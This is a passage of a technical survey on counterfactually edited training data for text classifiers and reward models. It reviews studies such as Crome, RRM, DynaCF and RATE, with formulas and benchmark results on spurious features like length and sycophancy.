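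Developers who pay for revisions could instead pay for new examples. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared the two for inference. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, separately on the 8,300 originals and revisions from the 2019 study, on 8,300 ordinary examples from the same source (SNLI), and on the 1,700 originals alone. They tested each version on MNLI, which contains inference examples from more varied kinds of text.

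Training on the 1,700 originals and their revisions together worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary examples. The combined set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one, so there is little reason to pay for revisions as training data.

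One test appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct answer. The model trained with revisions did worse on this test than the other two models. In inference data, hypotheses with words such as "no" and "not" are already more likely to be contradictions, and the researchers suspect that the revisions strengthened this association.

### Valid features that nobody edited

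*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how revisions could make a model worse. For example, suppose the premise is that two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that "the two children near the lady are eating something". An editor replaces "eating" with "drinking", which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. The word "two" appears in both versions, so the model learns that it doesn't affect the label. If another editor then changes "two" to "three", the model may miss the contradiction.

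The paper's linear model makes the argument precise. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. Each example has valid features $x_r$, whose relation to the label is stable, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to it may change:

$$x_r = y\mu_r + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

The noise has unit variance, and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ each have length 1. A least-squares fit of $y$ gives weight to both kinds of feature because both predict the label.

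An ideal edit moves all the valid features from one class's average to the other's and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. Each spurious value then occurs once with each label, so its weight falls to zero. If editors change only some of the valid features, the rest also occur with both labels, so their weights fall to zero just as those of spurious features do.

Whether incomplete edits are better than none depends on how much they cover. Let $a$ be the squared length of the edited part of $\mu_r$, which is the share of the valid signal that editors changed. The error is the mean squared difference from a model that uses all the valid features and no spurious ones, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label:

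$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with edits} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

The error rises from 0.17 to 0.30 if editors cover a quarter of the signal, and falls to 0.07 if they cover three quarters. The two errors are equal at $a = 1/2$. Joshi and He give a higher threshold of about 0.767, but their proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited valid features. Including it gives the formula above.

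To test the idea on real text, they sorted the inference revisions by type of edit. Most of the edits change a few words or a short phrase. Each training set had 1,400 examples, which were either all ordinary examples or 700 originals and 700 edits of one type. RoBERTa then classified examples with different types of edit.

| Training data | Insertions | Word replacements | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
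| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one type of edit helped most with that type and reduced accuracy on the others. When the researchers drew new samples of the data, training on word replacements no longer reduced accuracy on insertions. Training on insertions still reduced accuracy on negation, from 66.8% to 57.8%.

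For yes-or-no questions about a passage, however, adding word replacements to a larger training set improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. In another inference experiment, where only 10% of the 7,000 examples were edits, training on insertions no longer lowered accuracy on negation. Ordinary examples can thus preserve features that the edits leave out.

Accuracy on MNLI also rose as Joshi and He added more types of edit to the training data. They started with insertions and added one type at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Adding more revisions from the same collection helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data did better. Joshi and He suspect that workers soon repeat the same kinds of edit. On MNLI, BERT scored slightly higher after training on revisions than on ordinary examples (60.2% against 59.7%), but the stronger RoBERTa scored lower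 (70.0% against 73.8%).

### Harmless uses of an edited word

Edits can also teach a model to rely too heavily on the words that editors do change. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) replaced part of the training data for sentiment, sexism and hate speech classifiers with edited versions, keeping its size the same. They measured macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For sexism, BERT's score fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on text from the original source but rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on text from elsewhere. Sentiment and hate speech showed the same pattern, with smaller gains on text from elsewhere.

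Editors changed a gendered word in 79% of the sexism revisions. One editor made "Females should not commentate on sport" non-sexist by replacing "Females" with "AI". The edit changes the target of the remark, which does affect whether the remark is sexist. But a model can fit the pair by treating "females" as a sign of sexism wherever it appears.

A follow-up study by Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested for this error in posts that mention gender or other identities. BERT wrongly flagged 37% of the non-sexist posts as sexist when its training data included revisions, compared with 16% when it did not. It also missed fewer sexist posts, 33% instead of 64%, so part of the increase in false alarms may come from BERT flagging more posts of both kinds. For hate speech, the false alarm rate rose from 36% to 43%.

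The one exception was HateCheck, a set of 3,728 purpose-written test cases, where BERT's false-alarm rate for hate speech fell from 24% to 8% when it was trained with revisions. It then correctly classified sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. Many of the hate-speech revisions had changed emotional words rather than the name of the group, which may have taught the model to consider both. Training only on edits to identity words produced the most false alarms on HateCheck, and mixing in other edits reduced them.

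### How often an edit should change the label

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) analyse such associations one word at a time. They argue that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding, because context can reverse what a word contributes, as when "amazing" follows "not" or appears in a sarcastic review.

Suppose positive and negative uses of "amazing" are equally common, but the people who collect examples discard a fraction $r$ of the negative ones because they seem odd. The share of positive labels among the remaining examples with "amazing" is

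$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

Discarding half of the negative examples raises the share of positive examples from 1/2 to 2/3. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce this bias, and it makes small biases easier to detect. A share of 52% is 0.4 standard errors from an even split after 100 occurrences and 4 standard errors after 10,000.

Editing can restore the balance. Suppose the share for "amazing" is 2/3 in the originals and the edits leave the word in place. If edits reverse the label half the time, the share in the edited examples becomes 1/2. If every edit reverses the label, the share becomes 1/3 and the bias changes direction, as it did for "romantic" in the revised reviews. Gardner and colleagues prove that reversing half the labels restores the balance if the chance of changing the label doesn't depend on which words are present or edited.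 They call such independence unrealistic for human edits and offer the result as a guideline. They recommend that edits change the label about half the time and that developers monitor the balance for each word.

Their own data fit the guideline. In edited yes-or-no questions, the median word had a 43% chance of appearing with a changed label, and most words no longer predicted the answer. In edited film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited set had about as many predictive words as the original.

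When originals and revisions are combined in equal numbers, as Kaushik and colleagues did, words that editors leave alone appear equally often under both labels. The words they change to flip the label still predict it. When making reviews positive, workers most often removed words such as "bad" and "worst" and added words such as "great" and "best". Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify ordinary reviews accurately. Whether such an association is spurious depends on what the developer wants the classifier to learn.

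### Edits in the era of large language models

Language models have made edits easier to produce, but the edits don't always change the label. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues compared human edits with those of ChatGPT and two smaller models in *People Make Better Edits* (2023). For hate speech, classifiers trained on human edits did best on text from new sources, with those trained on ChatGPT's edits close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. The smaller models often changed too little to reverse the label, so the training set contained wrong labels.

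Machine edits can also make tests too easy. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that classifiers often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o and its smaller version than on the original test sets.

Larger models are less easily misled by two nearly identical examples with different labels. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on inference examples from the 2019 collection. In one condition, the prompt also included the test example's edited counterpart with its label. Adding the counterpart raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on examples with revised premises from 74% to 90%, while GPT-4's stayed at about 90%. Neither model simply copied the counterpart's label. The counterpart was given in the prompt and not used for training, so the result doesn't show whether training on edits helps large models.

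More recent designs also include edits that should not change the label. *SALAD* (2025) trains classifiers on both kinds of edit, using a language model to write the ones that change the label. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) audits four current language models on 2,046 pairs from HateCheck. The edit changes the label in 600 pairs and preserves it in 1,446. The label-preserving pairs can show whether a model reacts to an identity word when it shouldn't, which is the error that Sen and colleagues found in classifiers trained on revisions.

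### From class labels to preferences

A class label records which side of a boundary a text falls on, while a preference label records only which of two texts is better. Changing a film review's rating from 3 to 4 stars out of 10 leaves the review negative, so the edit doesn't change its class label. A labeller asked which version is more favourable would still choose the second. Preference data can therefore use smaller edits, but a preference label doesn't show whether either text is good.

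The difference also affects the weights of words that the editor leaves alone. Suppose a classifier gives "romantic" a weight of 3, "gripping" 1 and "dull" −1, and calls a review positive if the weights add up to more than zero. "A romantic, gripping film" scores 4 and "A romantic, dull film" scores 2, so the classifier wrongly calls the second review positive. In logistic regression, the negative example pushes the weight on "romantic" down with a strength of 0.88, while the positive one pushes it up with a strength of only 0.02, so training on the pair makes the classifier rely less on "romantic".

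Suppose a reward model has the same weights and a labeller prefers the gripping film to the dull one. Both texts contain "romantic", so its contribution cancels and Bradley-Terry training on this pair leaves its weight at 3. In a linear reward model, one-word pairs don't change the weights of unedited words, whether those weights are spurious or valid. So neither the benefit that Kaushik and colleagues found for unedited words nor the harm in Joshi and He's linear model applies directly. A neural network could still change its response to "romantic", because its words share parameters.

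Variety in the edits is also important because, if none of them changes the tone, replacing ordinary pairs with edited ones can remove the only evidence about how much tone matters.

Reward models can also rely too heavily on an edited word. If "100" is always in the preferred response, a reward model can fit the data by rewarding "100" everywhere. The guideline from *Competency Problems* suggests that "100" should be in the preferred response in about half of its comparisons, with the question determining which half. The boiling-point question and the question about minutes in an hour and a half form such a balanced set, since "100" is preferred to "90" for the first question and "90" is preferred for the second.

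## Reward models trained on counterfactual pairs

To balance comparisons by hand, as with "100" and "90", someone has to list the features that might mislead a reward model. Ordinary responses differ in more ways than anyone can list, so researchers have tried to produce corrective pairs automatically.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues showed why counterfactual pairs are needed. They trained reward models on comparisons of simulated robots' behaviour. The data included distractor features, which have no effect on the true reward. The reward models made few errors on held-out comparisons, but robots trained to maximise the learned rewards performed poorly.

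Reward models for text fail in a similar way. *DynaCF* trained one from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses separately. The reward model was right on 91.3% of the easy comparisons, where the correct response has the more elaborate style, but on only 41.3% of the hard ones, where the incorrect response does, which is worse than guessing.

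### Answers under the wrong prompt

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds new pairs by moving existing answers between prompts, so nobody has to edit an answer or choose an attribute. In some pairs, an answer written for the prompt beats an answer written for another prompt. In others, both answers come from another prompt and the label is a tie, which enters the Bradley-Terry loss as half a win for each response.

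The ties add information that the original labels lack. In the boiling-water example, a preference for "100 °C" over "90 °C" gave the equation $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 2$ for the weights on correctness, size and having three digits. Suppose a developer puts the same two answers under the question "What is the capital of France?" Both are now wrong, so correctness no longer differs, but the numbers still differ in size and digit count. Labelling the pair a tie gives

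$$w_2 + w_3 = 0$$

and subtracting this from the first equation leaves $w_1 = 2$. One single-token edit and one tie have determined the weight on correctness, which previously took three questions.

The tie doesn't separate correctness from familiarity, the fourth candidate reason. Neither number is common in text about the French capital, so the two answers don't differ in familiarity under the new question either, and the data still determine only the sum $w_1 + w_4$. Moving a pair to another prompt shows the effect of features of the text alone, such as length, formatting or the size of a number. It cannot separate correctness from familiarity because both depend on how the answer relates to the question.

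The calculation also assumes that a feature has the same weight in relevant and irrelevant answers. A neural network could give larger numbers a higher score when the answer is relevant and give size no weight when it is irrelevant, and this would fit both labels.

### Crome's edited answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines such ties with edited answers in a method called Crome. The method is based on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An answer has causal attributes, such as accuracy, and spurious attributes, such as length. The question determines which attributes are causal, and the true reward depends only on the question and those attributes. Causal and spurious attributes can affect each other. The researchers assume that the link between causal attributes and reward stays the same across labellers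 and writers, while the reward's correlations with spurious attributes may change.

The developer therefore needs to know only the causal attributes, and Crome gets these from a language model. The training data come from UltraFeedback, and the steps are as follows:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with its chosen and rejected answers, and names five attributes that matter for judging answers to it.
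2. It rewrites the chosen answer five times, making it worse in one attribute each time, and the rejected answer five times, making it better in one attribute each time.
3. A language model checks that each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
4. The chosen answer counts as preferred to its degraded versions, and each upgraded version counts as preferred to the rejected answer it came from.
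5. The researchers put pairs of original or rewritten answers under unrelated questions and label them ties. In one such neutral pair, two answers about an English Renaissance comedy appear under a question about programming serial connections.

Unlike CLAIR's revisions, each of these rewrites targets a single attribute.

Together, these steps produce about 20 new pairs for every original one. Srivastava and colleagues then filter them with a reward model trained only on the original data. They keep a preference pair if this model assigns the correct answer less than an 80% chance of winning, and a tie if it assigns either answer more than a 70% chance. The ties that remain are cases where ordinary training produced a clear preference between two irrelevant answers. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so roughly one in eight new pairs is kept.

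The loss adds a term for ties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. With $\Delta$ as the score difference between the two answers in a pair, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The paper's printed formula has an extra minus sign before the tie term, which would reward large score differences. The version here matches the paper's description. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. A tie contributes about 0.69 to the loss when the scores are equal and about 1.55 when they differ by 3 points.

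### How well the edits isolate an attribute

Crome's edits are much larger than one token. In one example, the prompt is a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes that matter. To make the chosen answer less accurate, it replaced the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat with a claim that they "make the sky brighter", and changed several other statements. To worsen the format, it turned the table into prose.

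Format and length are also the paper's standard examples of spurious attributes. But an attribute can be spurious for one question and causal for another, and format and length can matter here because the user asked for a table.

The upgrades to the rejected answer in this example show how hard it is to change one attribute at a time. That answer lists greenhouse gas emissions without explaining how they cause warming. To improve its accuracy, Gemini added that the gases trap heat in the atmosphere. It made almost the same addition to improve completeness and clarity. All three rewrites passed the check that nothing else had changed. A label on any of these pairs shows that the added explanation improves the answer, but not whether it does so through accuracy, completeness or clarity.

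Srivastava and colleagues checked for some side effects. The length difference between the two answers was usually closer to zero in the edited pairs than in the originals, and the upgrades did not make answers more flattering to the user. These results are reassuring about length and flattery, but they don't rule out side effects that nobody measured.

### The recovery theorem

An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), included a theorem that the 2026 version leaves out. It describes when edits to causal attributes are enough to recover the true reward, under five assumptions:

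- Every attribute is either present or absent.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of causal attributes and products of two causal attributes, and most of the weights are zero.
- The learned reward has the same form but may also include spurious attributes.
- Causal attributes do not affect spurious ones.
- Each edit reverses exactly one causal attribute and holds the others fixed.

The theorem also supposes that the learner knows the exact difference in true reward for each edited pair. Of all the weights that fit these differences, it picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values. Let there be $k$ causal attributes, $\ell$ spurious attributes and $m$ edited pairs, and let $\theta$ be the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the learned ones. With high probability,

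$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_2 \;\le\; c\,\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1 \left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains the true weights left after setting aside the largest ones, whose number is proportional to $k$. The result is attractive because it depends on the number of spurious attributes only through a logarithm. Going from a thousand spurious attributes to a million increases the second term in the brackets by only about 40%.

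The bound gives little information about Crome as the researchers use it. The proof sets aside fewer than $k/80$ weights, so it guarantees exact recovery only when there are more than 80 causal attributes for every nonzero weight. Crome uses five attributes per question. With $k = 5$ and the proof's constant of about 5.7, the bound on the error is at least 4.5 times the sum of the absolute true weights, while the selection rule alone ensures that the error is at most twice that sum.

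The proof also depends on the selection rule. If causal attributes don't affect spurious ones, an edit leaves length unchanged, so length cancels in every edited pair, as the word "romantic" did in the linear reward model. The theorem gives length a weight of zero because the rule favors small weights. Bradley-Terry training on a mixture of original and edited pairs has no such rule, so it can keep whatever weight on length it learned from the original pairs.

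Srivastava and colleagues themselves point out that the fourth assumption can fail. They describe spurious attributes that change along with causal ones, and give the example of an answer that changes length as it becomes clearer. Suppose every clearer version is also longer by one unit, and labellers prefer it with log-odds of 2. The edited pairs then determine only

$$w_{\text{clarity}} + w_{\text{length}} = 2$$

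Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit, and their absolute values have the same sum, so the theorem's selection rule doesn't distinguish between them. The neutral pairs do. If the developer puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, clarity about the original topic no longer counts but the lengths still differ, so the linear model gives $w_{\text{length}} = 0$ and a weight of 2 on clarity.

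### Benchmark scores

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM and with ordinary training on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled response pairs. They built Bradley-Terry reward models and pairwise models from Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has 9 billion parameters. A pairwise model reads both answers together and predicts which is better, so it isn't strictly a reward model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

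| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry: ordinary | RRM | Crome | Pairwise: ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

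Crome's largest gains were in safety. As a Bradley-Terry model, it scored 0.9 points below RRM on Chat and 3.3 points below on Chat-Hard, which contains trick questions and subtly different answers. The researchers also tested two other base models, for six comparisons with RRM in total. Crome was ahead on safety and reasoning in all six, but behind on Chat in five and on Chat-Hard in three. Its advantage is therefore uncertain on Chat-Hard, the category that most resembles small edits.

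On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, from the same source as the training data, Crome scored slightly lower than both alternatives. Its Bradley-Terry model got 74.0%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training and 74.8% for RRM. As in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments, testing only on pairs similar to the training data would have missed most of the difference between the reward models.

The researchers also tested the models on reWordBench, which changes the wording or presentation of RewardBench examples while keeping the meaning. The benchmark was not publicly available, so they rebuilt it from its description. On this rebuilt version, Crome's average accuracy was 69.8% as a Bradley-Terry model and 72.7% as a pairwise model, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for RRM.

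Crome's pairwise model beat RRM on 21 of the 23 changes, but its gains varied widely. It gained about 50 points on two of the four changes that add "jailbreak" instructions, which are meant to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Those four changes account for about three fifths of the average gain. The gain on paraphrases was 5.6 points. The model did 31.1 points worse than RRM when the change appended the losing piece of code to the winning one and vice versa.

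Srivastava and colleagues also ran a more direct test of spurious features, using 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. Reward models trained the ordinary way got 63.5% of these right, compared with 67.7% for those trained with RRM and 83.2% for those trained with Crome, although the researchers had not specified length as a feature for Crome to ignore. Part of this gain may come from safety questions, where the correct answer is often a brief refusal. A reward model that got better at recognising harmful requests would improve on such pairs even if it still gave some weight to length.

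Using the pairwise models to train a language model or select responses gave smaller differences. After DPO training on pairs labelled by Crome, a language model had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 56.2% for RRM. Without the length correction, RRM was slightly ahead, at 79.6% against 78.5%. In a safety test, each reward model chose the best of several answers to each harmful prompt. As the number of answers increased from 2 to 32, the share of successful attacks rose less with Crome (from 32.2% to 39.4%) than with ordinary training (from 32.8% to 42.1%).

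### What the ties add

If the argument for neutral pairs is right, training on attribute edits alone should leave some spurious preferences in place. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by training pairwise models with edits alone and with different kinds of tie. Paraphrase ties pair an answer with a reworded version of itself. For aligned ties, a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style. The table gives the gain over RRM in percentage points.

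| Added training pairs | RewardBench | Chat-Hard only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits alone | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Edits and unrelated-question ties | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Edits and paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Edits and aligned ties | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Edits and both unrelated-question and aligned ties | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

On RewardBench, training on edited pairs alone scored lower than training on edited pairs with unrelated-question ties. Almost all of the difference comes from Chat-Hard, where adding the ties turned a 7-point loss into a small gain. This fits the idea that a reward model learns which differences matter from edited pairs and which to ignore from ties. Rewarding every upgraded answer doesn't teach the model to ignore whatever else changed in the upgrade.

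However, the paper overstates its results when it says that every kind of tie outperforms edits alone. Unrelated-question ties lowered the score on reWordBench, while paraphrase and aligned ties slightly lowered it on RewardBench. Only the mixture improved both scores. Edits alone also did much better than RRM on reWordBench, even though RRM already uses ties.

Edits can reduce some spurious preferences without ties if their side effects vary. For example, some upgrades might lengthen an answer and others shorten it, just as the size of the correct number varied in the three number questions. Ties are needed for features that always change in the same direction as the intended attribute, and for features that the edits never change but the original pairs reward.

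The kind of tie also affects what a reward model learns. An unrelated-question tie needs no rewriting, so the content can't change by accident. But as the French capital example showed, it leaves open whether a feature should count when the answer is relevant. Srivastava and colleagues write that these ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant, which still allows it to favour bullet points in relevant answers. An aligned tie tests style in a relevant answer, which may explain its advantage on reWordBench. However, it relies on the language model to match the content, and the researchers found that the match was imperfect.

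### Separating length from content

Aligned ties depend on editing style without changing content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, apply the same principle to length, a single spurious feature that they specify in advance. They describe a response as the product of its content and length, and generate two kinds of edit.

A content-fixed edit changes a response's length but keeps its meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler, repeating a sentence or paraphrasing. A length-fixed edit changes the content but keeps the length about the same, for example by removing a detail or substituting other information. The researchers divide lengths into five ranges and treat responses in the same range as equally long. A classifier checks whether the content stayed the same.

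The researchers first use the content-fixed edits to test for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. The researchers generate several versions of A that are as short as B and several versions of B that are as long as A. They compare each version of A with the original B, and each version of B with the original A. If the preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons, they treat the original preference as length bias. With three versions of each response, the threshold is four reversals out of six.

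They then add two kinds of pair to the training data. If A′ is a version of A with the length of B, the new label prefers B to A′. If A″ has the same length as A but worse content, the label prefers A to A″. Together these imply the ranking

$$A'' < A' = A < B$$

Kim and colleagues report that the retrained reward model showed less length bias, and that a language model trained with it wrote more concise responses.

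The new ranking places B above A, which can contradict the original preference. When it does, the method overrules that preference because the reward model's choice changed after the edit. This is sound if the edit preserved everything a labeller might value. But suppose A explains that water boils at 100 °C only at sea level, and the shorter version omits "only at sea level". If the classifier labels the two versions as equivalent, the method will misclassify a preference for a useful qualification as a preference for length.

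Replacing 100 with 90 would count as a length-fixed edit here, since the two responses would almost certainly fall in the same length range. Training on the pair would help the reward model learn that content matters when length is fixed. However, "content" covers everything except length, so the method does not separate whether the number is true from how large or familiar it is.

### Edits as probes during training

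*DynaCF* also tests whether a preference survives an edit, but uses the result to weight the original pair. It makes the edits with fixed rules rather than a language model. For general chat, the rules remove headings, bullet points, repeated sentences and overconfident or flattering phrases. The rules are stricter for mathematics and code, and a valid edit must keep every number. Its token overlap with the original must also be at least 55% for chat, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics.

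Only the chosen response is edited. During training, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions against the rejected response. Let $m$ be the original margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and let $m_j$ be the margin after the $j$th of $K$ edits. The sensitivity of the pair is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} |m - m_j| \;+\; \mu \times (\text{share of edits after which the rejected response wins})$$

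where $\mu$ sets the penalty for reversals. In the main experiments, the pair's Bradley-Terry loss then has the weight

$$\max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Suppose a pair's margin is 2, and it falls to 1.7 without headings and to 1.5 without repetition. The average change is 0.4, so the pair has a weight of 0.6. Because the formula uses the absolute change, a fall from 10 to 9 reduces the weight to the minimum of 0.1, even though the preference is hardly in doubt.

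The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench for reward models built from Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Weights computed once, before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Weights updated throughout training | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Updating the weights clearly improved accuracy on the hard comparisons, but only to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. With the larger Qwen3-8B, accuracy on these comparisons rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Weights computed before training made results worse, presumably because an untrained reward model doesn't yet have the preferences that the edits are meant to test. Scoring the edited responses increased the compute needed for training by about 12%.

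The researchers also tried training on the edited pairs directly, with the edited response still labelled as better than the rejected one. This lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% when the extra pairs were given more weight. Both are above the 71.9% average for ordinary training. The experiment did not include ties between a response and its edited version, so it isn't evidence against neutral pairs.

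Lowering a pair's weight reduces the influence of doubtful evidence but doesn't supply better evidence. If the better-formatted response won every comparison in a dataset, lower weights would slow learning but wouldn't train the reward model to ignore formatting. *DynaCF* also can't test pairs of bare answers such as "100 °C", which contain no formatting or filler to remove. It gives these pairs their full weight, so training on them is unchanged.

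### What the benchmark gains show about reasons

In Crome, a language model chose the attributes, wrote the edits and checked them. The original UltraFeedback labels also came from a language model, GPT-4. Any consistent criteria for preferring one answer to another in Crome's training data therefore come from language models, and may differ from those that human labellers use.

When Srivastava and colleagues instead generated edits for five commonly spurious attributes, such as emoji, length and the use of active or passive voice, accuracy on RewardBench fell considerably. Crome's gains therefore depend on which attributes are edited, not just on having more edited text.

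Crome adds something beyond the direct judgements of the language model that wrote its edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% when it judged RewardBench pairs itself, while the pairwise model trained on its edits scored 87.9%. With Gemma-3-27B-IT as the editor, the figures were 83.0% and 85.2%. However, a model can outperform its teacher on a benchmark and still have learned the teacher's idea of what counts as accurate or clear.

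That idea varies between language models. For 50 UltraFeedback questions, the researchers compared the five attributes chosen by Gemini with the five chosen by Gemma. Two other language models judged that about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five matched on average. When Gemma replaced Gemini for the attributes and edits, Crome's accuracy on reWordBench fell from 73.1% to 67.9%, and it scored below RRM on Chat-Hard.

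Benchmark labels don't record reasons either. In one RewardBench example, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The response labelled as better declines and recommends a lawyer. The ordinary model, RRM and Crome all gave a higher score to the response that drafts the notice. Srivastava and colleagues describe the case as subjective. A reward model that favoured answers only for being shorter would have matched the label.

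## Tests of existing reward models with edited responses

One can test whether a reward model favours short answers by shortening an answer without changing its content and comparing the two scores. This test works on any reward model one can run, and doesn't require labels or the training data. The edits in this section range from one word to a complete rewrite.

### Why ordinary responses mislead

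*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains how an easier method fails. This method, which the paper calls naive, is to sort existing responses into those with an attribute and those without it, and subtract one average score from the other. Suppose the negative film reviews in a collection contain more typing errors than the positive ones. A reward model that penalises typing errors and ignores sentiment will give the positive reviews a higher average score, however many reviews one compares, although the true effect of sentiment is zero.

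The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect of the attribute on the score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big]$$

Here $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are the same response with and without the attribute. A collection of ordinary responses contains only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the missing version, for example by changing "the worst movie" to "the best movie". They told it to change nothing else, but it also corrected typos, so the difference in score between the original and the rewrite includes the effect of those corrections.

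The RATE method therefore adds a second rewrite that restores the original attribute, and compares the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so the correction does not affect the comparison.

They tested this by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its score. The table tracks one review, which originally began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

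| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. Across the whole collection, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while RATE's estimate stayed close to it.

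Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two main assumptions. The first is that unintended changes follow the same distribution whichever way the attribute changes. The second is that these changes affect the score separately from the attribute, so that a typing error lowers the score by the same amount in a positive review as in a negative one.

The first assumption fails when the side effect depends on the direction of the edit. If GPT-4o adds a sentence to make an answer more helpful and removes one to make it less helpful, the two rewrites still differ by a sentence, so RATE measures helpfulness and length together.

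Single-token edits have only this second kind of side effect. Changing "100 °C" to "90 °C" and back restores the original exactly, so the second rewrite corrects nothing. Both rewrites change the number's size and digit count along with its correctness, so RATE can't separate their effects.

When the researchers applied both methods to well-known reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of the naive method. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so confidence in RATE's figures depends on its success in the artificial tests and on how well GPT-4o follows instructions.

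### Five attributes and human judgements

A reward model that responds to length may be right to do so if people also like longer answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared reward models' choices with people's choices on the same edited pairs. They studied five attributes:

- length
- structure, such as a numbered list
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
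- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

The researchers used 100 questions for each attribute. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing.

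GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to amplify the attribute, and then rewrote that version to reduce the attribute. As in RATE, the researchers compared the two rewrites. These edits can change nearly every word. In one illustration, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

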